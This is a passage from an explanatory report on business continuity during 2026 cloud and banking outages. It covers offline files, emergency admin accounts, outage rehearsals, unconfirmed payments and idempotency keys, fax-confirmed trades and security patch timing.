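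Local copies also spread confidential material across laptops that can be lost. *The New Outlook for Windows Can Start without an Internet Connection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) shows that administrators can block offline mail for everyone or for selected mailboxes. At the time, Microsoft had not documented where the new Outlook kept its copies, which made them harder for a security team to inspect. A company that blocks offline mail for good reasons should know that it also loses its easiest fallback.

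As a reasonable compromise, the firm could keep a small folder of perhaps 20 documents that it would need within a day, such as the contact list, current prices and open contracts, on two or three encrypted laptops. Downloading all of OneDrive to every machine would expose far more data and help very little. Without an approved folder, staff are likely to make their own arrangements, such as sending client files to a personal account.

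### A second channel, agreed beforehand

Law firms found out on 13 November how much they depended on email. Law360's *Microsoft Outage Highlights Need For Law Firm Backup Plans* reports that firms of all sizes scrambled to restore normal operations that day. Lawyers also have to consider their professional duties when choosing a substitute. The Tech-Savvy Lawyer's *AWS Outage Resolved*, a blog post about an earlier outage at Amazon's cloud business, lists the duties that apply in the US when a cloud service fails: competence with technology, confidentiality and supervision of outside suppliers. A group chat on personal phones is quick to set up, but it puts client information on a service that nobody at the firm has checked.

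Traders who moved to WhatsApp faced a similar problem, because many financial firms must keep records of their business messages. Kerner advises chief information officers to have backup communications in place. Choosing the channel early gives a company time to check whether it is secure, keeps a record and would fail at the same time as email. Microsoft Teams went down with Outlook on 12 November, so a company whose desk phones run through Teams could have lost its phones and email together.

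Employees also need a list of phone numbers. The new Outlook shows a user's saved contacts offline but not the whole company address list, where most employees look up colleagues they rarely speak to. A printed sheet or a list saved on each phone is enough if somebody updates it when staff change. The list also gives some protection against fraud if the rule is to call back on the listed number whenever a caller asks for money or a password. This matters during an outage because people expect odd calls from unfamiliar numbers.

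Staff must also know when to switch. Pepperdine University's *When Tech Fails, What's Your Plan B?* suggests that teachers tell students in advance how long to keep trying to connect to an online class, for example 15 to 20 minutes. That limit would have suited the Microsoft outage quite well, since customers waited about that long for the first notice. A fixed limit is especially useful when a service only partly fails, because people can waste a whole morning trying to use it. George Mason University's account of an earlier Microsoft 365 failure describes partly loaded pages, repeated retries and out-of-date content rather than a complete stop.

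Customers need instructions as well. During a Microsoft outage in January 2026, KLN Oceania asked anyone with an urgent enquiry to phone their usual representative (*Temporary Email Delivery Disruption*, 2026). In a *Customer Notice* about another failure, the shipping company ISS directed urgent matters to its local offices and duty phones. Both companies posted these instructions on their websites, which is sensible as long as whoever edits the site can sign in without Microsoft.

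Phoning a large number of people is slow. One person making five-minute calls reaches 12 people an hour, so a team of four would need more than four hours to speak to 200 customers. A small firm should decide beforehand which 20 customers to call.

Staff should keep a list of what they sent and agreed, whatever channel they use. Business email queued during the November outage eventually arrived, but after the January outage, Stanford University's *Action Needed* (2026) told staff that messages and calendar invitations sent to or from Microsoft accounts over ten hours were lost and that senders would have to resend them. The university told people to check their Sent folders for those hours. Staff who had kept a list would also have known which messages mattered most.

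### Emergency access accounts

Besides saved files and a phone list, a company needs an emergency access account, also called a break-glass account. This is a tightly guarded administrator account for getting into the company's own systems when normal sign-in fails. Microsoft publishes detailed guidance on setting one up in Entra ID, the identity service behind Microsoft 365.

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency access accounts, so that one lost key or blocked account doesn't lock the company out. Each has the Global Administrator role, which carries very broad powers over the company's Microsoft systems. The accounts must exist only in Microsoft's cloud, because an account that depended on the company's own servers or another identity provider could fail along with them.

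An administrator signs in to the account with a certificate or, preferably, a passkey, which can be on a small physical security key. The sign-in method should differ from the one other administrators use every day, because the everyday method may have failed. Microsoft advises the company to store the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorised people can reach them, and to set aside a secure computer for using them. The credentials must not expire, and they should not be automatically removed for lack of use.

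The emergency account also needs to be exempt from any rule that blocks or restricts sign-in, as Microsoft advises. Many companies block administrators who are abroad, use an unapproved laptop or can't confirm a prompt on their phone. These rules keep intruders out, but they could also block the emergency account when somebody needs it.

This leaves a very powerful account with fewer barriers than an ordinary employee's, and monitoring is meant to make up for that. Every use should alert other administrators, and somebody should then check whether it was a drill, a real emergency or a break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Enterprise users* also calls for close monitoring, along with strict control of the passwords and second factors. Microsoft's alerts can be sent by email, text message or other methods, but email alone would be a poor choice, for the same reason that the hotel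 in Brühl never got its chlorine warning.

The company should check at least every 90 days, and whenever the IT staff change, that authorised people can still sign in with the emergency accounts and carry out an administrative task. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that without tests a company may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired, somebody has disabled an account or the alerts don't work.

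All this is a lot for a team of eight, but *Don't Get Locked Out* (Tiffiany, 2026), published on Microsoft's community site for nonprofits, says every organisation needs these accounts. A small firm could keep the essentials by buying two security keys, putting one in the office safe and the other in a safe elsewhere, and sending the alert to two directors' phones.

### Locked out, or the provider is down

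An emergency account only helps when the service itself is working and an administrator can't sign in. All the situations in Microsoft's guidance are of this type, including a failure of a separate identity provider, phones that can't receive codes, and the departure of the last person with full access.

On 23 February 2026, a fault at Duo, a service that asks users for a second proof of identity, affected new logins to Outlook, Teams and OneDrive at the University of Arizona, according to the university's notice (University of Arizona, 2026). An administrator whose emergency account did not use Duo could still have signed in and then changed the rule for people with urgent work. Microsoft suggests preparing such temporary rules in advance. Otherwise a tired administrator may switch off the second check for everybody, which would make it easier for anyone with a stolen password to get in.

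On 12 November the fault was in Microsoft's own servers, so no customer's administrator could repair it, whatever account they used. If Entra itself is down, the emergency account fails too, because it is an Entra account.

| What has failed | Does the emergency account help? | What else staff need |
|---|---|---|
| The second check at sign-in, as with Duo | Yes, an administrator can relax the rule | The second channel while they wait |
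| The only administrator has left | Yes | Usually nothing |
| Microsoft's email service | No | Saved files and the second channel |
| Microsoft's sign-in service | No | The same, plus separate ways into other critical applications |
| Workday or another supplier | No | A way to do the work by hand |

The fourth row matters because so many other applications use the company's sign-in. When an employee opens an expenses program, the program sends the browser to the identity provider and opens only when the browser returns with a signed confirmation. Okta, which sells identity services and a remedy for this problem, points out that an application can run perfectly on the company's own premises and still be useless if it can't reach a cloud identity provider. People who have already signed in may be able to keep working for a while, which can make the failure look random at first.

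Microsoft says that most organisations need emergency accounts for other critical systems as well as for its cloud. The dependency map shows which systems these are. For each important application, the company should ask whether an administrator can sign in without the shared identity provider, and where the sign-in details are kept. A password manager is a poor place to keep them if staff sign in to it through that same provider.

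### A rehearsal that takes less than two hours

In an invented firm of 12 people that inspects lifts, the office manager books the inspections and sends out safety certificates. The colleague who covers for her during holidays should do the rehearsal, because her laptop is the most likely to lack the files and she can't work from memory as the manager might.

The colleague has to handle an ordinary request from a customer who wants to move Friday's inspection and needs a copy of the current certificate the same morning. Another employee plays the customer, and an observer keeps time. The colleague knows the date of the exercise but not the task.

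Turning off one laptop's internet connection is enough for the rehearsal. Nobody turns off the firm's email or changes a setting that others rely on. Workday's outage began with a test that reached live data, and a rehearsal for 12 people doesn't justify any such risk. The observer warns whoever monitors security that the emergency account will be in use.

| Start | Task | Pass criterion | Result |
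|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Disconnect the laptop and begin work | Colleague switches to the fallback by 9:50 without a prompt | Passed at 9:47 |
| 9:50 | Telephone the inspector and the customer | Both answer by 10:00 | Failed: the customer's number was in a shared Outlook folder |
| 10:00 | Find Friday's appointment and the current certificate | Both open by 10:15, in the right version | Failed: the certificate had a blue cloud beside it |
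| 10:15 | Agree a new time and deliver the certificate | Customer confirms both by 10:35 | Passed, with a printed copy of the certificate |
| 10:35 | Two administrators fetch a security key and sign in on a separate, connected computer | They can view the list of users by 10:50, and a director has the alert by 10:55 | Failed: sign-in worked, but the alert went only to email |
| 11:00 | Reconnect and enter the new appointment in the normal records | By 11:15 a second person finds it once, with the right time | Passed at 11:08 |

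When a task fails, the observer writes down why and then supplies what was missing, so that one early failure doesn't hide any later ones. For example, the colleague could not have attempted the 10:15 task without the customer's number. The pass criteria are times and results that an observer can see. The colleague's confidence is not a useful criterion, because she may well feel confident until the certificate fails to open.

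The firm could add Schuler's third subject by telling the colleague that there is no confirmation of a supplier's payment, but this needs its own procedure.

Afterwards the firm writes down what it will change:

| Failure | Action | Who | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's number out of reach | Save a contact list on both laptops and print a copy each month | Office manager | Two days |
| Certificate online only | Mark the certificates folder "Always keep on this device" on both laptops | Covering colleague | Same day |
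| Alert sent only by email | Add a text message to two directors, then test it | Administrator | One week |

A published record from Synthetic Users (2026), a software company, has the same elements. In March the company rehearsed losing its infrastructure and its AI provider at the same time. It listed follow-up actions, each with an owner and a date, and scheduled the next exercise for September. It also reported meeting all its recovery time objectives (the planned time limits for restoring each system after a failure). But the engineering lead's sign-off line has a date and a placeholder instead of a name, which shows how easily such a document becomes a formality.

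Disconnecting a laptop only roughly imitates an outage. It is harsher than the Microsoft failure because it also cuts off websites that were still working on 12 November, though it is easier in that the colleague knows at once that nothing will load. To imitate a slow, partial failure, the observer could leave the laptop connected, forbid Microsoft 365, and say every few minutes that the service may be coming back. This would test whether the colleague keeps to the 20-minute limit.

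### Whether rehearsing helps in a real outage

Many people recommend exercises. Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told Reuters that companies were under growing pressure to test whether their backups work. ECRI's *When healthcare systems go dark* advises hospitals to assign roles, learn their suppliers' recovery procedures, and train. This is expert advice and doesn't measure how much better a prepared organisation performs.

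The most detailed case is in the University of Georgia's *Your plan for the next system outage*. The article says companies have to assure auditors they can recover, and usually base that assurance on a meeting of people who want to say the plan works. Its main example is Patelco, a California credit union with about 530,000 members. A ransomware attack in June 2024 took most of Patelco's banking services offline for more than two weeks. Patelco reported more than $39 million in quarterly losses tied to the attack, and a $7.2 million settlement with customers was awaiting court approval.

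Patelco's losses show what a long outage can cost, but they are weak evidence that rehearsals help. Testing that would mean comparing Patelco with a similar credit union that had rehearsed before a similar attack. A specialist quoted in the article says he has seen the same overconfidence in every outage he has worked on. He is presumably called in when things have gone badly, so he would see few organisations whose plans worked.

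The accounts of November have the same gap. Channel Africa reports that telephones and fax machines limited the damage for some businesses, but it doesn't compare firms that had practised using them with firms that improvised. A rehearsal might have revealed Goh's difficulty, or he might have known about it for years and had no cheap way to fix it.

A rehearsal can reveal things that don't work and train people to cope with an outage. If the certificate won't open on a disconnected laptop in January, it won't open there in an outage in February unless somebody changes the setting. The firm doesn't need a study to know that changing it removes one obstacle. Training is also supposed to make people faster and calmer in situations they haven't practised, but the evidence above for this is thin.

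Even the inspection is probably worth its price for the lift firm. Each exercise takes about five hours of staff time, or $300 at $60 an hour, so two a year cost $600. Suppose a day without email and files costs the firm $5,000. If such a day comes once a year, the rehearsals break even by preventing 12 per cent of that loss. If it comes once in five years, they would have to prevent 60 per cent, and the firm might do better to fix the three faults and rehearse less often.

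The firm can gather some evidence of its own by giving a different colleague a different task next time. If that person also finds everything within the limits, the improvement came from the changes and not only from the first colleague remembering the exercise. The firm can also use the observer's form in a real outage to record when staff switched to the fallback and which files failed to open. A single outage would show whether the rehearsal had tested the right things, though it would not prove that practice made the difference.

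## Payments whose status nobody can confirm

Schuler's rehearsal also covers payments. Unlike trying again to open a file, retrying a payment can do harm, because the company may pay twice.

A payment has an unknown status when the company has sent it but nobody has confirmed or rejected it. During an outage, any of four events could explain the silence:

| What happened | If the company pays again | If the company waits |
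|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the bank | The supplier gets one payment | The supplier gets nothing |
| The request reached the bank and failed there | One payment, if the cause of the failure has gone | The supplier gets nothing |
| The request is waiting in the bank's queue | Two payments, once the queue clears | One payment, late |
| The bank paid, but its confirmation got lost | Two payments | One payment, on time |

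The company sees the same frozen page whether or not the payment went through. Extra confirmations wouldn't remove the doubt. If the bank waited for the company to acknowledge its confirmation before paying, that acknowledgement could get lost too, and the bank wouldn't know whether the company had received the confirmation. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and it has no complete solution on an unreliable connection.

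Waiting avoids a double payment, but it can be expensive. In November 2023, an error at The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, delayed some people's pay. Fortune (2023) reported complaints that the delay put automatic mortgage, rent and credit card payments at risk. The Clearing House said the error affected only a very small share of transactions.

### What bank customers saw on 16 November

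During the bank's outage, some Chase customers received the message "Some services aren't available. We're working on them. Please try back later" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). That advice is reasonable for somebody who wants to see a balance but risky for somebody who has just sent the rent, because "try back later" could mean either checking on the payment or making it again.

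Many customers couldn't check the status of their payments. In *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages*, Dina (2026) breaks down the complaints about Chase on Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages. Balances and transactions accounted for 52 per cent, web log-ins for 21 per cent and transfers for 17 per cent. So the outage slowed payments and also hid the records that would have shown what had happened to them.

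Chase said that customers still had access to their accounts and funds, but some customers wrote on social media that they couldn't use their cash machine cards or complete transactions in branches. *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) also mentions trouble withdrawing money. If those reports are accurate, Chase's statement was too broad. The bank's admission that it was "taking longer than usual to service some customers" fits the reports better.

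The number of people affected is unknown. *'It is not cyber-related'* (Amure, 2026) cites one count of nearly 4,700 Downdetector reports at 2 p.m. and another of more than 20,000 by 2:22 p.m. The lower figure is probably a snapshot and the higher one a running total. Both are a tiny fraction of Chase's nearly 78 million active digital customers, but most people with a banking problem never report it to a website.

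Customers of other banks had trouble too. A transfer through Zelle, a service for sending money quickly between US bank accounts, depends on both the sender's bank and the recipient's bank. *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026) explains that people at other banks may have had delays if they were sending money to or receiving it from a Chase customer. Bank of America had drawn about 2,000 complaints by 2 p.m., although it said its systems ran normally all day and Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational. Both statements could be true while a Bank of America customer waited for money from Chase.

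The return to normal that evening doesn't show how many payments posted late, but accounts of that day describe slow transactions, not duplicate ones.

In June 2023, Chase customers said the bank had taken rent and bill payments from their accounts twice, and some spent about an hour on hold, Newsday (2023) reported. The next morning Chase announced that it would reverse the duplicates and adjust the related fees itself, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase Caused Double Online Transactions* (2023). The customers had not submitted these payments twice, so a duplicate on a statement doesn't prove that the sender did. A tenant who had already asked the landlord to return the second payment could have received refunds from both the landlord and the bank.

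### Who pays for a late payment

Amure reports that, after the 2026 outage, neither Chase nor Wells Fargo had announced automatic refunds of fees by 6 December. Wells Fargo customers had been unable to log in, check balances or move money for part of 2 December. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advises people to ask their bank to refund overdraft and late fees caused by an outage, but the bank may refuse.

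Chase charges $34 for an overdraft, up to three times a business day, so a customer whose incoming money arrived late could owe $102 in a day. It waives the fee for customers who finish the day no more than $50 below zero. At Wells Fargo the fee is $35, with the same limit of three a day, but customers get an extra business day to cover the shortfall. Chase was working normally again by Monday evening, so some late transfers may have arrived in time to prevent a fee.

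The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes banks liable for damages if they don't make a properly requested transfer in time. But it excuses a bank that took reasonable care and failed because of something beyond its control, or whose customer already knew about the technical fault when ordering the transfer. A customer who reads about an outage and then sends the rent may therefore have a weaker claim than one who sent it an hour earlier. The Act covers only consumers, so a company has to rely on state commercial law and its contract with the bank, which its finance team should read before an outage.

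### Making a repeated request harmless

Software can often remove the risk of paying twice. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Pressing a lift's call button five times still brings one lift. Payment processors, the companies that carry out payments for businesses, can give a payment this property with an idempotency key, which is a unique code attached to the request:

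1. The company's software creates a key for one particular payment and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the key with the amount and the recipient's details.
3. The processor looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the processor stores it and starts the payment.
4. If no answer arrives, the company's software sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The processor recognises the key and returns the result of the first request, without making another payment.

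The company can then repeat the request without knowing which row of the first table applies. If the original never arrived, the repeat makes the payment. If the original succeeded, the repeat retrieves the lost confirmation. If the original is still in progress, the processor can say so. If the original failed, some processors return the same error to every repeat, so the company needs a new key to try the payment again.

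This works only if the program uses the same key for every attempt at a payment. A badly written program creates a new key each time somebody presses the button, so the processor treats every press as a new payment. The program also has to save the key where it will survive a restart. If somebody changes the amount between attempts, a careful processor rejects the repeat, because the same key would otherwise refer to two different payments.

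Processors also delete old keys, in some cases after as little as 24 hours, so a company that retries on the third day of an outage may have lost its protection against paying twice without noticing. Keys don't work across providers either. Switching to a backup provider is safe for email, but it is one of the easiest ways to duplicate a payment already in doubt, because the second bank has no record of the first request.

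An invoice number in the reference field gives less protection against duplicate payments than an idempotency key. It helps people find the payment later, but most banks will send two payments with the same reference. Accounting software may warn that somebody has already paid an invoice, unless one clerk typed "7731" and another typed "INV-7731".

### What "pending" and "accepted" mean

A company that can't safely repeat the request has to find out what happened to the first one. Payment systems describe progress with status messages, and the important ones come down to three:

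| Status | Meaning | May the company pay again? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Somebody has the request and hasn't finished with it | No |
| Accepted | The system or the recipient's bank has agreed to it | No |
| Rejected | The payment failed and no money moved | Yes, after correcting the cause |

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, shows how these messages arise. The sender's bank sends the payment to FedNow, which checks whether the recipient's bank will accept it. If that bank agrees, FedNow moves the money between the two banks and notifies both. If it refuses or doesn't answer in time, FedNow rejects the payment. The recipient's bank can also accept the payment without posting it to the account straight away, for example if it needs to check something first.

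All this normally takes seconds. If the sender's bank doesn't learn the outcome, it can send a status enquiry, which lets it check on an earlier payment without creating a new one. The company can't send this message to FedNow itself, so it has to ask its bank, which is difficult if the bank's website and phone lines have failed.

"Accepted" on a bank's website may mean only that the bank has accepted the instruction, and the supplier could still be waiting for the money. The clerk should ask the bank whether the payment has left and whether the recipient's bank has confirmed it.

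The ACH network carries most US payroll and many supplier payments in batches. The recipient's bank usually sends no message when a payment succeeds, but it reports failures, generally within two banking days. A company that treats a missing confirmation as a failure would pay many of its ACH suppliers twice.

### Which payments a company can recall

The cost of a duplicate depends on how easily the sender can get it back. In outline, the US rules are:

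| Payment | Can the sender recover a duplicate? |
|---|---|
| ACH | The sender's bank can send a reversal within five banking days, but it may fail if the recipient has spent the money |
| Wire transfer | The sender can cancel before the bank acts on the order; afterwards, it usually needs the recipient's side to agree |
| FedNow | No cancellation; the sender's bank can request a return, which the other side may refuse |
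| Zelle | The sender can cancel only if the recipient has not yet enrolled with Zelle |
| Card | The seller can cancel or refund the charge, and the cardholder can dispute it |
| Cheque | The sender can stop it until the bank pays it |

The fastest payments are the hardest to recover, and a worried clerk will naturally choose a fast one for the second attempt. If the company sends an instant payment while an ACH payment is in doubt, it should expect to reverse the ACH payment.

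### A supplier payment, hour by hour

The lift inspection firm from the rehearsal buys test weights for $18,400 and pays by ACH through its bank's website. The example and the firm's rules are invented.

**10:05.** The office manager submits the payment and the page times out. She doesn't press the button again. Instead she takes a picture of the screen and starts a log entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
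| Supplier and invoice | Test weights, invoice 7731 |
| Amount | $18,400.00 |
| Sent | 10:05, bank website, by the office manager |
| Supplier's account | Ends in 4417, unchanged since March |
| Last thing on screen | "Request timed out"; no bank reference |
| Status | Unknown |
| Second payment | Only if both directors approve |
| Next check | 11:00, by telephone to the bank |

She marks the invoice "in doubt" so that nobody includes it in the afternoon's payments. She also deducts $18,400 from the cash she considers available, even though the supplier still treats the invoice as unpaid. If the payment went through, only $11,600 of the $30,000 in the firm's account is left.

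At 11:00, the bank answers the telephone but can't see today's payments. The office manager writes down the time and the name of the person she spoke to.

**12:00.** The supplier calls to say its driver will load the weights only if the firm can give a bank reference by 17:00. Delivering them tomorrow instead would cost $150. The office manager explains that she has sent the payment but the bank can't confirm it, and says she will call again by 16:30. She doesn't say the supplier has been paid, because she doesn't know whether it has.

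At 12:40, a fraudster emails the firm in the supplier's name, blaming the bank outage for the missing money, quoting the correct invoice number and asking for payment into a new account. The office manager calls the number on the printed contact list instead of replying or calling the number in the email. She asks for the accounts clerk she usually deals with, who says the supplier has not changed its bank.

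The invoice number proved nothing, since anyone who had read the supplier's email could have found it. Three days after the Chase failure, Boggs (2026) reported in *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data* that hackers had obtained some customers' marketing data in an attack unrelated to the outage. Someone who knows where a company banks can write a more convincing message about that bank's problems.

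Even if the clerk had confirmed the new account, the firm wouldn't have used it that afternoon, because its rules require a second person to repeat the call and approve the change on a normal working day. The new bank details also wouldn't show whether the first payment had gone through.

At 13:00 the directors consider a second payment. The office manager can't authorise it, because she entered the first and may be too eager to fix the problem. Both directors must accept in writing that the firm might pay twice, the money must go to the account already on file, and the supplier must promise to return any duplicate. The firm must also be able to afford both payments. It can't, because they would total $36,800 and overdraw the account by $6,800.

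Even with more cash, waiting would be cheaper. Suppose the directors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the first payment went through. A duplicate would cost $250 in staff time and borrowing, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the firm would never recover the $18,400. The expected cost of paying again is

0.6 × ($250 + 0.02 × $18,400) ≈ $371,

compared with $150 for a later delivery. If the delay would instead cost the firm a $2,000 job, and it had the cash, a second payment would make sense. The directors can't know the 60 per cent accurately, but in this example waiting for the $150 delivery is the better choice unless the chance is below about 24 per cent.

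At 16:00 the bank's record is available again and shows one payment of $18,400 to the account ending in 4417. The bank accepted the payment at 10:06 and will deliver it the next morning. The confirmation had been lost. The office manager copies the bank's reference into the log and phones the supplier, and the driver loads the weights.

If the record had shown the payment as "rejected", she could have submitted it again as a new one. If it had shown "pending", the firm would have kept waiting. If it had shown no payment, she would have asked the bank whether the list was complete before doing anything, because a system that has just come back may still be working through its queue. If it had shown two payments, she would have asked the bank for a reversal that afternoon and told the supplier to expect it.

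### Closing the books

The firm then reconciles its records, comparing them with the bank's to establish what it actually paid. For invoice 7731 the amount, the account and the date all match, so the office manager marks the invoice as paid, removes the "in doubt" flag and attaches the log entry. She records the payment once, dated the day the bank accepted it.

She also has to check every other payment from that day, one by one, because matching totals can hide mistakes. Suppose the firm had also sent $600 to each of two inspectors, and the bank paid one of them twice and the other not at all. The firm's list and the bank's would both show two payments totaling $1,200. She could find the mistake only by comparing the names or references.

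A single check at 16:00 is also too early for an ACH payment, because the supplier's bank could still return it. The office manager checks for a return after two banking days, and again before the end of the fifth banking day, while the firm can still reverse a duplicate. If the month had ended before the bank's record came back, the accountant would have listed the $18,400 as unresolved and corrected it later. Recording a guess as fact would have been worse, because people rarely recheck an entry that looks finished.

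### Trades agreed by telephone

Schuler's briefing uses the example of financial traders, who had a related problem during the Microsoft outage. Two traders can agree a deal by telephone in a few seconds. Each firm then normally receives a written confirmation of the terms, which settlement staff use to exchange the money and the securities. On 13 November traders kept making deals, but the confirmations piled up.

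Ryutaro Kimura, a bond strategist at BNP Paribas Asset Management in Tokyo, told Bloomberg that desks were completing trades by telephone and fax while the backlog of confirmations made settlement harder, according to 凤凰网's *微软服务宕机，金融圈退回了“传真机时代”* (2026), a Chinese report on the Bloomberg story. Andy Kent of the London broker Kyte Broking also thought the outage did more harm to processing than to dealing. He expected institutions to trade less until automatic processing returned.

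Unlike the office manager, these traders knew that a deal existed, but they could be less sure that both sides had written down the same terms. Suppose one trader sells bonds with a face value of $5 million at 99.15 per cent of that value, and the buyer hears 99.50. The difference is $17,500, and neither side will notice until they compare confirmations.

The precaution is to recheck the terms before settlement. Rita Elkazzi, UBS's head of execution sales for Australia and New Zealand, moved to other channels and added checks of trade summaries, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026). A junior trader in Hong Kong had to handle faxed confirmations and check the expiry dates of options two or three times, according to Butcher's *Without emails, junior traders had a horrible experience of forgotten processes*. Fax lets people keep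 working, but it brings back mistakes that newer systems had removed. Kevin Rodgers, a former head of currency trading at Deutsche Bank, told Butcher that faxes used to contain typing errors that could lead to wrong trades.

Some firms paused trades instead. The Hong Kong trader said colleagues held off on structured trades, which have complicated terms, because nobody wanted to fax the settlement details. Risk.net's *Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading* (2026) also describes term sheets and confirmations stuck in outboxes. Pausing was probably sensible when a deal could wait, because a long document leaves far more room for error than a price and a quantity.

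The backlog can also cause duplicates. A confirmation that a broker faxed on Friday morning may arrive again by email once the queue clears, and a clerk who enters both will record the same trade twice. If both copies carry the same trade number and the clerk's software rejects duplicate numbers, the trade is recorded only once. For trades that begin with a telephone call, the two traders need to agree on that number before they hang up.

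## How quickly to install security fixes

Companies that install a security patch immediately risk breaking a working system, but waiting leaves a known flaw open to attackers. It is still uncertain whether patches caused any of the November outages, but companies face this choice every month, and the commentators give conflicting advice about it.

### Waiting for others to go first

As Chicago's chief information officer, and later at a hedge fund, Goldstein let patches "bake in", waiting to install them until other organisations had done so and found out whether they broke anything. He calls this a sensible precaution but writes that "we no longer have that luxury", citing how soon attackers used the PHP flaws.

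Waiting to install patches had weaknesses even before AI. It works only if someone else installs the patch first. If every company waits a week, none of them will see the patch's faults until the eighth day. Waiting also catches only faults that appear quickly. Microsoft's July update ran for more than three months before it failed, so no reasonable wait would have exposed the bug.

Other experts worry more about haste. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety about "the theoretical risk of a breach" was causing a rush to eliminate flaws. He said AI finds flaws at machine speed while testing and deployment safeguards are "stuck at human speed". Amit Shah, founder of InstaLILY AI, said the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses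 maintain critical systems* (2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts that hurried patches break things, because staff don't always have time to test every update. He still thinks companies have to accept the disruption, and compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The comparison slightly understates the risk of patching, because a highway department chooses when to close a bridge and puts up signs, while a bad patch causes an outage without warning.

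Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks sees danger in both the high volume of patches and AI-assisted hackers, and says there are "no silver bullets". He is probably right, but that doesn't help an administrator decide what to do with a particular patch.

### How many fixes there are

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one day each month. For 10 November, Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,093, the figure that Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, took from Microsoft's own security team. Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, gave a higher number, and the security firm Qualys told Reuters that it was more than 1,200. Comparing Muncaster's breakdown with the one in Security NEXT's *MS、月例更新で脆弱性1000件超に対応* (2026) shows where the difference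 lies:

| What an attacker could do with the flaw | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Gain greater powers on a machine | 535 | 536 |
| Run code from a distance | 296 | 296 |
| Read information | 156 | 157 |
| Everything else | 106 | 246 |
| Total | 1,093 | 1,235 |

Nearly all of the extra 142 flaws are outside the three largest classes. Muncaster doesn't explain the higher count, but it probably includes flaws in other companies' code that Microsoft distributes, or flaws Microsoft had fixed earlier in the month. Security NEXT's count of 1,093 excludes one such flaw in a software library from the Chinese company Tencent. Neither total was a record, because Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October.

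Of the 1,093 flaws, 726 were in Windows, and Microsoft combines its Windows fixes into a few large updates. Another 59 were in SQL Server, a database program that many small firms don't run. Qualys reported that the number of flaws was nearly 20 times higher than a year earlier, but the work of installing fixes has grown less than that. Each update now changes much more code, though, so it can break something in more ways, and the change responsible is harder to identify.

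Fixes from other suppliers add to the work. By Krebs's count, Adobe fixed at least 110 flaws that day and Mozilla fixed almost 100 in its Firefox browser, a week after Google had fixed 213 in Chrome. SAP, whose software many companies use to manage their accounts and inventory, fixed 43, about twice its average for the year.

Bank of America's figures of 1,000 contractors and 3,000 staff measure effort, not how many flaws the bank has closed or how many repairs went wrong. Few companies could copy the bank. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security says in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) that very large organisations can patch immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget will suffer most.

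### How soon attackers use a flaw

Cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth gave the most pessimistic forecast. In a post on 17 November, she called the flood of flaws a "vulnpocalypse", predicted "unprecedented technological instability" and warned that the outages were only the beginning. She also wrote that the mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen to "negative seven days", meaning that attackers typically strike a week before a fix exists.

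Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, compares Perlroth's figure with a less alarming one from the research firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck put the median gap between a flaw's publication and its exploitation at 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 the year before. Both figures can be right, because Perlroth's is a mean and VulnCheck's is a median. If attackers first exploited one flaw 500 days before its publication and four others 10, 80, 150 and 225 days after theirs, the median gap would be 80 days and the mean would be minus seven. A few flaws that attackers had exploited secretly for a long time could therefore produce Perlroth's number, even if most of the others left companies weeks to act.

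When attackers used publicly released demonstration code, 88 per cent of the exploitation CrowdStrike found came within 48 hours of the code's release. The danger can therefore rise suddenly, weeks after the patch came out, so a company that is holding a patch back needs somebody to watch for such code.

Many companies are slow to patch even by the more lenient measure, VulnCheck's median of 80 days. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a Moody's finding linked in Muncaster's article.

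The number of published flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. But Lichtenberg cites an independent recount that found hardly any growth in the number needing urgent attention because they were known or likely to be exploited. On that evidence, Perlroth is right about the volume of patching and the trouble it may cause, but the danger from attack has grown more slowly than the number of flaws.

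### PHP and the advice to go offline

The PHP case shows that companies sometimes have little time to install a fix. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. OpenAI said the security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with help from an OpenAI model, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026).

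The NSA (2026) issued its advisory on 21 October, not in November as "last month" in Goldstein's December article suggests. The advice was also more qualified than "patch or go offline". The NSA told organisations to list everything that used PHP, install the patches, log more network activity and replace versions too old to repair. It recommended taking a system offline only if an immediate update was not feasible.

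*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. The times below are in UTC. All entries except the last come from *Government websites shut down in Finland over critical security flaws* (Helsinki Times, 2026) and *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026). The last comes from Alspach.

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First attempts at exploitation |
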